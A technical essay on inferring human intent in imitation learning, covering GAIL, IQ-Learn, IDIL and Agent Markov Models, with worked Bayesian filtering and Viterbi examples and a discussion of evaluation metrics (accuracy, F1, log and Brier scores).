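# Intent Inference as a Test of Imitation Learners

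## Imitation learning and the meaning of intent

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. The algorithm receives no reward (a numerical score for good and bad outcomes), and in the usual setting it cannot ask the demonstrator for more examples. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and strategy games among its uses. Engineers mostly judge the trained algorithm by how well it does the task. But a robot that shares a workbench with a person also needs an estimate of what the person is trying to do at the moment, and an algorithm can do the task well without providing one.

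### Clearing a table

Seo and Unhelkar (2024), who propose an algorithm called Intent-Driven Imitation Learner (IDIL), introduce the problem with a small example. A person has to clear red, green and blue blocks from a table, in any order.

The state, $s$, is what an observer can see, namely where the person's hand is and which blocks remain. An action, $a$, is what the person does in one time step, such as moving a hand a few centimetres. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one clearing of the table. An imitation learner is an algorithm that turns demonstrations into a policy.

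A person can clear the three blocks from the table in six different orders. One person starts with red, another with blue, and either may choose a different order tomorrow. The recordings contain hand positions and blocks, but not the person's choice of which block to fetch next, even though that choice explains most of the hand's movement.

### Copying actions and matching occupancy

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from such recordings. It treats every recorded step as a separate exercise, with the state as the question and the person's action as the answer, and it picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

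$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the hand to a position that no demonstrator ever visited, the policy has no data for that position, and the next mistake is larger.

Occupancy matching deals with this by comparing where whole runs of behaviour go. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

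$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the measure sum to one. Suppose each action removes a whole block, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a third of people start with each colour. The pair "full table, take red" then has occupancy $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.033$. If half of those who took red go on to green, the pair "green and blue left, take green" has occupancy $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.015$. Dividing a pair's occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy. For taking red from the full table, this gives $0.033 / 0.1 \approx \tfrac{1}{3}$.

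Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on exactly this link. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to one policy only, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy has matched the demonstrator's policy. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, adjusts the policy so that the classifier fails more often, and repeats. In effect it solves

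$$\min_\pi D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy, $D_{JS}$ (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) is a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, and the entropy term $H$, with weight $\lambda$, favours policies that keep some randomness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which deals with imitation among several agents, still presents GAIL in this form.

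Training a policy and a classifier against each other tends to be unstable. IQ-Learn avoids this by learning a single function $Q(s,a)$, roughly the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This function gives both the policy, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and a reward function, which Garg and colleagues obtain by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$. IQ-Learn can therefore be used for inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that it is more doubtful whether GAIL counts as inverse reinforcement learning, because it does not recover the reward function.

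The gains over cloning can be large. Ho and Ermon compared the methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid walking task, cloning never got past 60 per cent of expert performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. On a reaching task, though, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts in these tests were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on a known cost function, so the recordings contain nothing like a person's choice between red and green.

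That choice causes trouble for any policy that depends on the state alone. If the red block is on the left, the green one is on the right, and people's hands start from various places in between, then at a given spot half the recorded hands move left and half move right. The best available $\pi(a \mid s)$ therefore picks left or right with equal probability at every step, and the hand wanders. Seo and Unhelkar blame this kind of ambiguity for IQ-Learn's poor returns in a simulated task where an agent visits landmarks in any order. The link between occupancy and policy doesn't help, because it holds for policies that depend only on the state, and these people aren't following such a policy.

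### Intent as a hidden variable

To address this, Seo and Unhelkar add a variable, $x$, for the person's intent, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, x)$. A second function, $\zeta(x \mid s, x^-)$, describes the intent dynamics, which are the probability of each intent now, given the current state and the intent $x^-$ one step earlier. In the block task, $x$ is red, green or blue.

Intent is a person's unobserved choice of what to pursue now, or how to pursue it. It shapes their actions and may change during the task. The researcher supplies the list of possible intents in advance, and the list has to be finite. The hard cases below show how much the choice of list matters.

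Philosophers use the word more broadly. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. The variable $x$ is closest to the intention with which someone acts, because the person moves a hand left with the further intention of taking the red block. It also fits Michael Bratman's observation in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. Nothing about the red block makes it the better first choice, but the person has to pick something and then moves accordingly.

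Intent in this sense is easy to confuse with related ideas, such as the final goal, which is an empty table. Everyone in the recordings shares that goal throughout, so it cannot explain why one hand goes left and another goes right.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. In the landmark task, the agent earns 10 points for each new landmark and loses 0.1 per time step. This function treats all landmarks alike, so an observer who recovered it perfectly would still not know where the agent was heading. An intent such as "fetch the red block" can formally be written as a reward function that applies for a few seconds, and some methods do infer intent that way. But the intent changes during the task, while the task's reward function stays the same.

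A subtask is a piece of the task, such as removing the red block, and it exists whether or not anyone is working on it. Researchers often model subtasks as "options", each with its own policy and ending condition. Seo and Unhelkar say an intent can be viewed as an option that lasts a single step. An intent has no ending condition; instead, $\zeta$ gives the probability at every time step of keeping the current intent or switching to another.

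A motive is the reason behind the choice. If two people reach for the red block, one for wages and one to please a friend, they have the same intent but different motives. A motive could enter the model only if it changed the probabilities of actions and the researcher had put a value for it on the list.

### Where the definition strains

A person might reach for the red block, stop halfway and take the green one. Several extensions of GAIL include a hidden variable for the demonstrator's strategy but, as Seo and Unhelkar point out, hold it constant for the whole episode, so they cannot represent this change of mind. A model with intent dynamics can represent it as $x$ changing from red to green. Because $\zeta$ depends on the state, the model can also capture a visible cause of the change, such as a colleague picking up the red block first.

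The definition handles this case, with two reservations. People decide before their hands turn, so the intent may switch at an earlier time step than the visible movement. Also, $\zeta$ depends on only one earlier intent. Someone who is interrupted and switches from red to green, but means to return to red, has a plan that $x$ does not record. Bratman's later book treats intentions as elements of partial plans, according to the summary from the Center for the Study of Language and Information. By that standard, $x$ captures only the part of an intention that is currently guiding the hand.

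It is harder to say whether habitual actions have an intent. Someone who has cleared this table a thousand times may start with the leftmost block without thinking. Under the definition, that person has an intent, because $x$ is whatever unobserved choice shapes the actions, and $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ contains no condition about deliberation. It is less clear that the ordinary word "intent" applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long tradition that regards intentional action as a manifestation of our rational capacities. Seo and Unhelkar also call intent a cognitive construct, but their model does not distinguish a considered choice from an automatic one.

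If a person's habit is so rigid that the state alone determines the action, $x$ does not help predict what that person does, and an ordinary policy is enough. In a data set that mixes people with different habits, $x$ helps by indicating which habit a person has. An inferred value of "red" is therefore decent evidence about where the hand is going, but much weaker evidence about what the person was thinking.

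The definition works worst when one action serves two aims. Suppose a person lifts the red block partly to remove it and partly to reach the green one behind it. Because $x$ has a single value at each time step, a model whose possible intents are red, green and blue has to omit one of the aims. Giving red and green a probability of one half each doesn't fix this, because those probabilities represent an observer's uncertainty about which single intent is correct. The researcher can add combined intents to the list, but three blocks then give seven possible intents and ten give 1,023, and the running time of IDIL's inference step grows with the square of that number.

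Side effects make intent harder to infer. The person may foresee that lifting the red block will shake the table and send the green one rolling off, whether or not they want it to fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". Lifting the red block may be intentional while knocking off the green one is not, and the hand movement is the same as when both are intended. An observer could tell these cases apart only from later behaviour. If the green block stays put, a person who wanted it gone will eventually reach for it.

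### Three questions about a learner

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, separate replicating an expert's actions, matching an expert's returns, and understanding the expert's behaviour. Their main interest is in biased and imperfect decision-making, which is wider than intent, but the division carries over. One can ask of any imitation learner:

- Does it do the task well? The usual measure is task return, the total reward that its policy collects.
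- Does it predict the next action? The measure is the probability it gives to actions in demonstrations it has not seen.
- Does it recover the intent? The measure is agreement with some record of what the person was actually pursuing.

A learner can pass one of these tests and fail another. A policy that always takes the red block, then green, then blue clears the table every time. But if people split evenly over which block they take first, it gives zero probability to what two thirds of them do. A policy that gives each colour a one-third probability predicts that first choice as well as the state allows, but it has no variable that could represent the person's choice. Adding a hidden variable is not enough, because it might track something else that helps prediction, such as how fast people move.

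Seo and Unhelkar write that a high return shows that an algorithm has found one near-optimal behaviour, but does not imply that it has captured the intents of the people it learned from. They leave behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn out of their intent comparison on the grounds that each learns a single behaviour.

They claim more for IDIL. According to their abstract, IDIL does better on measures of intent inference because it creates a generative model, and such inference is crucial for human-agent interaction. A generative model of behaviour can produce whole sequences of intents and actions, and so gives the probability of any observed sequence. In IDIL, $\pi$ and $\zeta$ together form this model. The claim combines three premises that could fail separately. In particular, being generative cannot by itself explain why IDIL would outperform another generative method.

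1. A generative model of behaviour makes it possible to infer intent.
2. Such a model infers intent more accurately than its rivals do.
3. Accurate inference of intent matters for interaction between people and artificial agents.

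## How a generative model of behaviour reveals intent

The first premise, that a generative model makes intent inference possible, rests on applying Bayes' rule at each time step. If people who want the red block usually move left and people who want the blue one usually move right, a leftward movement is evidence that the person wants the red block. The evidence is stronger the more often the first group moves left compared with the second.

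### The Agent Markov Model

Seo and Unhelkar represent the demonstrator with the Agent Markov Model (AMM). Unhelkar and Shah had already built a learning method around this model in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior* (2019), for cases where an observer knows only some of the factors behind an agent's decisions. The hidden variable in an AMM can be any mental state, and in IDIL it is intent.

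The model combines the policy and the intent dynamics introduced above, written here with time steps as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, x_t)$ and $\zeta(x_t \mid s_t, x_{t-1})$. The first time step has no earlier intent, so Seo and Unhelkar put a placeholder symbol there, and $\zeta$ then supplies the starting probabilities as well. To generate behaviour, one draws an intent from $\zeta$, draws an action from $\pi$, lets the world respond, and repeats. The probability of a whole run is therefore a product:

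$$p(x_{1:h}, s_{1:h}, a_{1:h}) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{h} \zeta(x_t \mid s_t, x_{t-1})\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x_t) \prod_{t=1}^{h-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $T$ is the physics of the task, for example where the hand ends up after a push to the left. It doesn't depend on $x$, because the model assumes that intent affects the world only through the person's actions. *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly for its extension of the AMM. When an observer compares two possible intent sequences for the same recording, the $T$ factors are identical and cancel, so inferring intent from a complete recording requires $\pi$ and $\zeta$ but no knowledge of the physics.

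An ordinary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ fails here. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 0.55. Seeing the agent go left then multiplies the probabilities of the red and blue hypotheses by the same 0.55, so if each started at one half, each stays at one half, even after a thousand actions.

The failure comes from the policy's inputs, though, not its training algorithm. Behavioural cloning can learn $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ if it receives the intents as an extra input, and Orlov-Savko and colleagues trained a supervised version this way. IDIL itself learns its policy by running IQ-Learn on states with an intent attached. Seo and Unhelkar's reason for excluding cloning and IQ-Learn from their intent comparison therefore holds only for versions like the ones they tested, which received no intents.

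### Updating the estimate after each action

Online inference estimates the current intent from the actions so far. Let $b_t(x)$ be the posterior probability of intent $x$ after the observer sees action $a_t$. By Bayes' rule, $b_t(x)$ is proportional to the probability of $a_t$ under intent $x$ times the probability of $x$ just before the action.

In the AMM, the action depends only on the current state and intent, so the first factor is simply $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, x)$. To get the second factor, the observer takes the previous posterior and allows for a change of mind:

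$$\bar b_t(x) = \sum_{x^-} \zeta(x \mid s_t, x^-)\, b_{t-1}(x^-).$$

The new state $s_t$ adds no evidence of its own about the previous intent, since $T$ does not involve intent. The observer then multiplies by the likelihood and divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$b_t(x) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, x)\, \bar b_t(x)}{\sum_{x'} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x')\, \bar b_t(x')}.$$

In an invented example, a person wants either the red or the blue block, and the two are equally likely at the start. At each step, the person moves left with probability 0.8 if they want red and 0.3 if they want blue, and otherwise moves right. The intent persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9. None of these probabilities depends on the state, which keeps the arithmetic short. The observer sees the person move left, left, then right.

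| Action | Red before the action | Red times likelihood | Blue times likelihood | Red after the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.727 |
| left | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.095 | 0.851 |
| right | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.153 | 0.504 |

After the first movement to the left, the posterior probability of red is $0.400 / (0.400 + 0.150) = 0.727$. Before the second action, the observer allows for switching in both directions, which lowers the probability to $0.9 \times 0.727 + 0.1 \times 0.273 = 0.682$. The second movement to the left then raises the probability of red to 0.851.

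The third action almost cancels the first two because intents can change. A person who wanted red two steps ago may want blue now, so older actions count for less than recent ones. Each left favours red by a factor of about 2.7 and the right favours blue by 3.5, so if intents never changed, the two lefts would outweigh the right and the final posterior would be 0.670.

### Looking back over the whole sequence

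Once the task is over, an observer can use later actions to revise earlier estimates. This is hindsight inference, which has two common versions.

Orlov-Savko and colleagues use the forward-backward method, which gives a probability for each time step separately. A forward pass computes the joint probability of everything up to time $t$ and a given intent at $t$. A backward pass computes the probability of everything afterwards, given that intent. The product of the two is proportional to the posterior. In the example, the probabilities of red are 0.731, 0.687 and 0.504 once later movements are included. The second falls from 0.851 to 0.687 because the later movement to the right makes it more likely that the person wanted blue all along or had already switched. The last is unchanged because no movements follow it.

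The Viterbi algorithm instead finds the single most probable sequence of intents, and Seo and Unhelkar use a variant of it to fill in the missing intents during training. The direct approach would be to score every possible sequence. Three steps with two intents give only eight, but 100 steps with four intents give about $10^{60}$. The algorithm avoids this because, of all the sequences that end in red at time $t$, only the best one can be part of the overall winner with red at time $t$. It therefore keeps one score per intent:

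$$\delta_t(x) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x)\, \max_{x^-} \big[ \zeta(x \mid s_t, x^-)\, \delta_{t-1}(x^-) \big],$$

and records which earlier intent $x^-$ gave the maximum.

In the example, the scores after the first action are 0.400 for red and 0.150 for blue. After the second action, the best sequence ending in red is red-red, which scores $0.400 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.288$. The best one ending in blue is blue-blue, which scores $0.150 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.0405$. After the third action, red scores $0.288 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.0518$. Blue scores $0.0405 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.0255$, because staying with blue scores higher than switching from red. Red has the higher final score, and following the recorded choices backwards gives red, red, red.

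At every step the algorithm compares each possible current intent with each possible previous one, so it takes $O(h|X|^2)$ time for a sequence of length $h$ and $|X|$ intents. With 100 steps and four intents, that is about 1,600 comparisons.

The Viterbi path needs careful interpretation because it includes no measure of uncertainty. All eight sequences together give the observed actions a probability of 0.109, so red throughout has a posterior of $0.0518 / 0.109$, or about 0.48. It is the most probable sequence, but it is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The path can also contradict the online estimate. If the intent persists with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the Viterbi path is still red throughout, but the posterior for the last step favours blue, at 0.556. This happens because the sequences ending in blue have a higher combined probability than those ending in red,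 although none of them is individually more probable than red throughout. A robot that has to decide which block to leave alone at the current step should therefore use the online posterior. The Viterbi path is better suited to annotating a finished recording, where the annotator wants a single coherent sequence of intents.

### Predicting what comes next

To predict the fourth action, the observer averages over the intents. Red has a probability of 0.504 after allowing for a switch, so the probability of left is

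$$0.504 \times 0.8 + 0.496 \times 0.3 \approx 0.55.$$

That is barely better than a coin toss. The figure would be 0.75 if the observer knew that the person wanted red at the third step, and 0.35 if it was blue.

Knowing the person's intent helps fairly little in predicting a single step, since the hand can only move one position to the left or right. It helps more over a longer stretch. Suppose the person keeps the same intent for ten moves. Someone who wants red ends up six positions to the left on average, and someone who wants blue ends up four to the right. An ordinary policy that moves left with probability 0.55 ends up one position to the left on average, between the two blocks, where neither kind of person is going. Seo and Unhelkar make a similar argument for assistive robots, expecting a robot that has inferred a person's intent to anticipate their actions over extended periods.

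The benefit lasts only as long as the intent does. With a persistence of 0.9, knowing the current intent shifts the probability of left by 0.40 at the next step, by 0.16 five steps ahead and by 0.05 ten steps ahead. The two expected positions never differ by more than four, however far ahead the observer looks. A good $\zeta$ can extend the forecast a little, for instance by predicting that someone who has just removed the red block will go for the blue one. But if people change their minds every few seconds, knowing roughly what they want now is little help in predicting where they will be in a minute.

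### Several hidden factors at once

Intent is rarely the only hidden influence on behaviour. The Factorial Agent Markov Model (FAMM) of Orlov-Savko and colleagues replaces the single variable $x$ with several, each of which can change over time. In one of their simulated tasks, a first responder collects items in an area with radioactive zones. One hidden factor is urgency, which has two values and determines whether the responder ignores the radiation. The other is fatigue, which has three values and makes the choice of action more random:

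$$\pi(a \mid s, x_1, x_2) \propto \exp\!\big[Q(s, a, x_1) / x_2\big],$$

where $x_1$ is urgency, $x_2$ is fatigue and $Q$ is the long-run value of an action. Fatigue isn't an intent, since nobody chooses it. Including it can still improve the inference of intent, because a model without it might read a tired person's wrong turn as a change of plan.

Researchers can also apply an ordinary AMM to such a problem by giving every combination of hidden factors its own value, so that two levels of urgency and three of fatigue become one variable with six values. Orlov-Savko and colleagues compared FAMM with this approach. They trained on 100 sequences, with the hidden factors labelled in a quarter of them, and let the factors change during the task. FAMM's error in recovering the factors was 0.23, against 0.75 for the AMM. In a harder version, the responder could also send out a drone, and the hidden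 factors were fatigue and trust in the drone. The errors were then 0.34 for FAMM and 0.69 for the AMM.

These gaps are surprisingly large, given that the six-valued variable can express the same combinations. With all sequences labelled and the factors held constant, the two methods learned policies equally close to the true one, but their errors in recovering the factors were 0.22 and 0.55. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a guess with the right urgency but the wrong fatigue counts as half right when the factors are scored separately and as wrong when they are scored as a combination.

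FAMM also needs more computation as the number of combinations grows, because its forward and backward passes still sum over all of them. Orlov-Savko and colleagues made the task considerably easier by supplying the true probabilities with which the hidden factors change, so the algorithm only had to learn the policy. They also generated the behaviour from a FAMM, so the model's assumptions were correct by construction. They name the lack of human data as their key limitation.

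### Inferring intent without a model of behaviour

The first premise is right that a generative model is enough for intent inference, but an observer doesn't need one. Given a large collection of recordings with the true intent attached to every step, one could pick out those that begin with left, left, right and calculate the fraction in which the person wanted red at the third step. In the invented example, this fraction would approach 0.504, the same number as before, and the calculation would use neither $\pi$ nor $\zeta$. A classifier does essentially this, but it generalises across similar sequences, so it doesn't need examples of each one.

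Statisticians call the classifier's approach discriminative because it directly learns the probability of the intent given the behaviour. The generative approach learns the probability of the behaviour given the intent, then inverts it with Bayes' rule. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classic comparison, written when most researchers thought the discriminative approach was almost always better. It compares logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features of an example as independent once the class is known. Naive Bayes, with each action as a feature, would be the same calculation as the online update above if intents never changed and each action depended only on the intent.

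Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. But with $n$ features, it may need a number of examples proportional to $n$ to get close to its best performance, while naive Bayes can need only a number proportional to $\log n$. Naive Bayes counts examples to estimate each feature's probabilities separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough to estimate the probabilities for many more features. The logarithmic result requires that a good share of the features carry information about the class and aren't too strongly correlated. On 15 standard data sets, naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were mostly small data sets, which may have had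 too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory from two classes to many, and to the loss function used in practice to train logistic regression. They also tested both methods on image features from large pre-trained vision models. In every setting, naive Bayes again approached its own best performance faster than logistic regression approached its own. These results come from images and tables, so they can only suggest what happens with intent, where the features are actions that depend on one another through the state.

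Both methods received the same labels in those comparisons, but a generative model of behaviour can also learn from recordings without labels. It assigns a probability to the actions alone by summing over the possible intents, and training can raise that probability. Orlov-Savko and colleagues found that FAMM did nearly as well with a quarter of the sequences labelled as with all of them. In the drone task, the error was 0.34 with a quarter labelled and 0.30 with all. With no labels it rose to 0.46, even after the learned values were matched to the true ones in the most favourable way. Some labels are still useful, because an unsupervised model may find two groups of behaviour with nothing to show which one is called "red". An observer might also ask the person. *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification* (Unhelkar and Shah, 2018) combines observation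 of an agent with queries to it.

A classifier can recover some of this advantage if it is built on a network first trained to predict actions from the unlabelled recordings, but it then contains much of a behaviour model. Neither Orlov-Savko and colleagues nor Seo and Unhelkar compared their methods with a classifier trained on the same labels, so their results don't show how much of the performance comes from using a generative model.

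**Partial observations.** Suppose the camera misses the second action in the red-blue example. Without retraining, the generative observer allows for a possible switch at that step but skips the multiplication by the action's likelihood, and the final posterior for red is 0.342 instead of 0.504. This is simple only because the observer knows where the gap is and the probabilities don't depend on the state. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, in which the observer sees an ordered subset of the agent's actions and never sees the state. A generative observer then has to consider what might have happened in between, which requires $T$.

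In the most direct recent comparison, *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) infer where robots, pedestrians and vehicles are heading. For each candidate destination, their system uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible path by gradually removing the noise. The system steers each path towards the movements observed so far, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the destinations by how well their paths fit those movements. They report that it continues to treat several destinations as plausible while the evidence is ambiguous, whereas observers based on classifiers or simpler filters settle on one too early or become overconfident.

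Anschel and Keren blame the overconfidence on cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, because it rewards putting all the probability on the labelled destination. That explanation seems incomplete. If the same early movements lead to two exits equally often, the classifier minimises its average loss by giving each exit a probability of one half. Overconfidence is more likely to come from having too little data for the size of the network, which is common but not an inherent fault of classifiers. The generative system's handling of partial observations also depends on its training, because Anschel and Keren trained it on paths cut off at between 30 and 90 per cent of their length. One could train a classifier on the same shortened paths.

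**New intents.** If someone puts a green block on the table, a classifier with outputs only for red and blue can't identify green as the intended block. An AMM can keep its policies for red and blue, but the researcher needs to add a policy for green and the probabilities of switching to and from it. This requires recordings of people fetching green blocks. Anschel and Keren avoid this by giving their network the destination's coordinates as an input, so it can handle a new destination in the same environment without retraining. A classifier that scored each candidate from its coordinates would have the same advantage.

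A classifier is worse than a generative observer at detecting that the person wants something not on the list. Both methods force the probabilities of the listed intents to sum to one, so both will assign a high probability to a block even if the person is reaching for a cup. But the generative observer also computes the denominator of each update, which has no equivalent in a standard classifier. In the example, the three denominators are 0.55, 0.641 and 0.310, and their product, 0.109, is the probability of the observed actions under the model. If that probability is far lower than usual for recordings of the same length, none of the listed intents explains the behaviour well.

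The generative approach is most vulnerable to errors in the model. Suppose that a hand already moving left tends to continue left for a moment, whatever the person wants, and that the recorded state includes the hand's position but not its speed. The second leftward action in the example may then be due only to momentum. If so, it gives no new information about intent, and the probability of red should stay at 0.682. The update instead raises it to 0.851 because it treats the movement as fresh evidence. A classifier trained on labelled sequences would learn that a second left adds little. This sort of error makes naive Bayes less accurate than logistic regression when data are plentiful.

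Mistakes about switching matter just as much. On the same three actions, the final posterior for red is 0.670 if the observer assumes that intents never change, 0.504 with a persistence of 0.9 and 0.444 with 0.85. A modest error in $\zeta$ can therefore change which block the observer thinks the person wants. But the switching probability is a separate part of the model, so an engineer who learns that night-shift workers are interrupted more often can change it without changing the policy. A classifier learns the switching rate together with everything else, so correcting it usually takes new labelled recordings from the night shift.

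## Metrics for intent inference

Comparing a generative observer with a classifier requires scoring both against a record of what people actually intended. Such records are hard to get and sometimes wrong, but suppose for now that a correct one exists. In the red-blue example, the observer saw the person move left, left, then right. Suppose the true intents were red, red and blue, so the person changed their mind just before the last movement. The table shows the scores for the observer's online probabilities at each step, using natural logarithms.

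| Step | True intent | Observer's guess | Probability of the true intent | Negative log | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.074 |
| 2 | red | red | 0.851 | 0.161 | 0.022 |
| 3 | blue | red | 0.496 | 0.702 | 0.254 |
| Mean | | 2 of 3 correct | | 0.394 | 0.117 |

### Accuracy per time step

Intent-inference accuracy is the share of time steps at which the observer's most probable intent, $\hat x_t$, equals the true one:

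$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat x_t = x_t].$$

Seo and Unhelkar score IDIL this way, with $N$ covering every time step in the test set. A time step counts as correct if the observer gives the true intent the highest probability, by any margin. In the example, the accuracy is 2/3. The last step counts as a miss even though the observer gave blue, the true intent, a probability of 0.496. An observer that gave blue 0.01 would also have scored 2/3. An observer that assumes a persistence of 0.85 instead of 0.9 gives blue 0.556 at that step and scores 3/3, so a change of six percentage points in one probability raises accuracy by 33 points.

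Pooling time steps also gives long recordings more weight. Suppose an observer is right 90 per cent of the time in one recording of 300 steps, and 30 per cent of the time in each of three recordings of 20 steps. Its pooled accuracy is 80 per cent, but its average over the four recordings is 45 per cent. If each recording comes from a different person, the observer is usually wrong about three of the four people.

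Some researchers count uncertain predictions separately. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, study a robot arm that helps people who steer it with a joystick. They count a prediction as correct or incorrect only if the most probable goal leads the runner-up by more than 30 percentage points, and as uncertain otherwise. In the red-blue example the leads are 45, 70 and 1 points, so the observer is confidently right two thirds of the time, uncertain one third of the time and never confidently wrong. A separate uncertain category suits a robot that can withhold help, since help towards the wrong goal can be worse than none. But an observer can avoid confident errors by rarely being confident. The simplest method that Jain and Argall tested had the fewest confident errors but also the fewest confident successes, so the shares of correct,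 incorrect and uncertain predictions need to be reported together.

Ties cause a similar problem, because the score depends on how they are counted. Before the first movement, the red-blue observer gives each block a probability of one half. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* counts a hit whenever the true goal is among those the observer ranks highest, so this tie would score 1. An observer that always returns every goal would then have perfect accuracy, so the paper also reports precision, which divides each hit by the number of goals returned and would give ½ here. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) would score the tie 0, because it counts any tie as a miss on the grounds that an assistance system would have to pick one of the tied goals at random.

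### When some intents are rare

Suppose a worker spends 90 per cent of the time assembling a part and 10 per cent fetching tools. An observer that labels every step "assembling" is 90 per cent accurate but useless to a robot that is supposed to pass the tools.

Precision and recall score each intent separately. For a given intent, let $TP$ be the number of steps at which the observer names it correctly, $FP$ the number at which the observer names it but the person wants something else, and $FN$ the number at which the person has this intent but the observer names another. Then

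$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the chance that the observer is right when it names the intent, and recall is the share of the intent's time steps that it finds. $F_1$ is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. For the observer that always names "assembling", $F_1$ is 0.95 for assembling and 0 for fetching tools. The macro-$F_1$ averages these scores with equal weight for each intent, which gives 0.47. In the red-blue example, $F_1$ is 0.8 for red and 0 for blue, so the macro-$F_1$ is 0.4, well below the accuracy of 0.67.

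Real recordings can be far more imbalanced than these. *Temporal Action Segmentation* (Ding, Sener and Yao, 2022) surveys methods that label every frame of a video with the action taking place. This task closely resembles intent inference because both put one label on every time step. In a widely used set of breakfast videos, "fry pancake" takes up 639 times as many frames as "take butter". In a set of toy-assembly videos, the ratio between the most and least common actions is 2,604. Two methods with similar frame accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they label the shorter actions.

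Precision depends on how common the intent is in the test set. Suppose an observer detects 80 per cent of tool-fetching steps and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the others. If people fetch tools half of the time, its precision is 0.89. If they do so a tenth of the time, its precision is 0.47. A laboratory test that gives every intent equal time can therefore greatly overstate an observer's precision on a factory floor. Macro-$F_1$ has the further drawback of giving an intent with ten test steps the same weight as one with ten thousand, so luck on a handful of steps can decide which method scores highest.

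*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) applies the same formulas to whole recognition problems instead of time steps, and adds a false positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, where $TN$ counts the wrong goals that the observer leaves out. This rate shrinks as the list of goals grows. With ten candidate goals, an observer that names one wrong goal every time has a false positive rate of only 11 per cent, because it leaves out the other eight wrong goals.

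### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The log score uses the probability that the observer gave to the true intent:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log b_t(x_t).$$

A lower log score is better, and zero means the observer was certain of the right intent at every step. In the example the score is 0.394, the same as if the observer had given the true intent a probability of 0.67 each time. The last step was nearly a coin toss, and the log score counts it as one. If the observer had given blue a probability of 0.01 at that step, the score would have been 1.70. Jain and Argall report the log score alongside the share of time correct because it exposes confident mistakes. One method in their tests was often sure of the old goal after the user had changed goals, which worsened its log score.

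The log score can penalize a single error too heavily. If the observer gives the true intent a probability of zero even once, the score is infinite, however good the other predictions were. A wrong label can have the same effect as a real mistake. Engineers usually prevent infinite scores by setting a floor on the probabilities, but the choice of floor then affects the result. In a test of 100 steps, one such miss adds 0.07 to the average log score with a floor of 0.001 and 0.14 with a floor of one in a million.

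The Brier score, common in weather forecasting, squares the errors instead. Its one-class version follows a single intent, say red:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(b_t(\text{red}) - \mathbf{1}[x_t = \text{red}]\big)^2.$$

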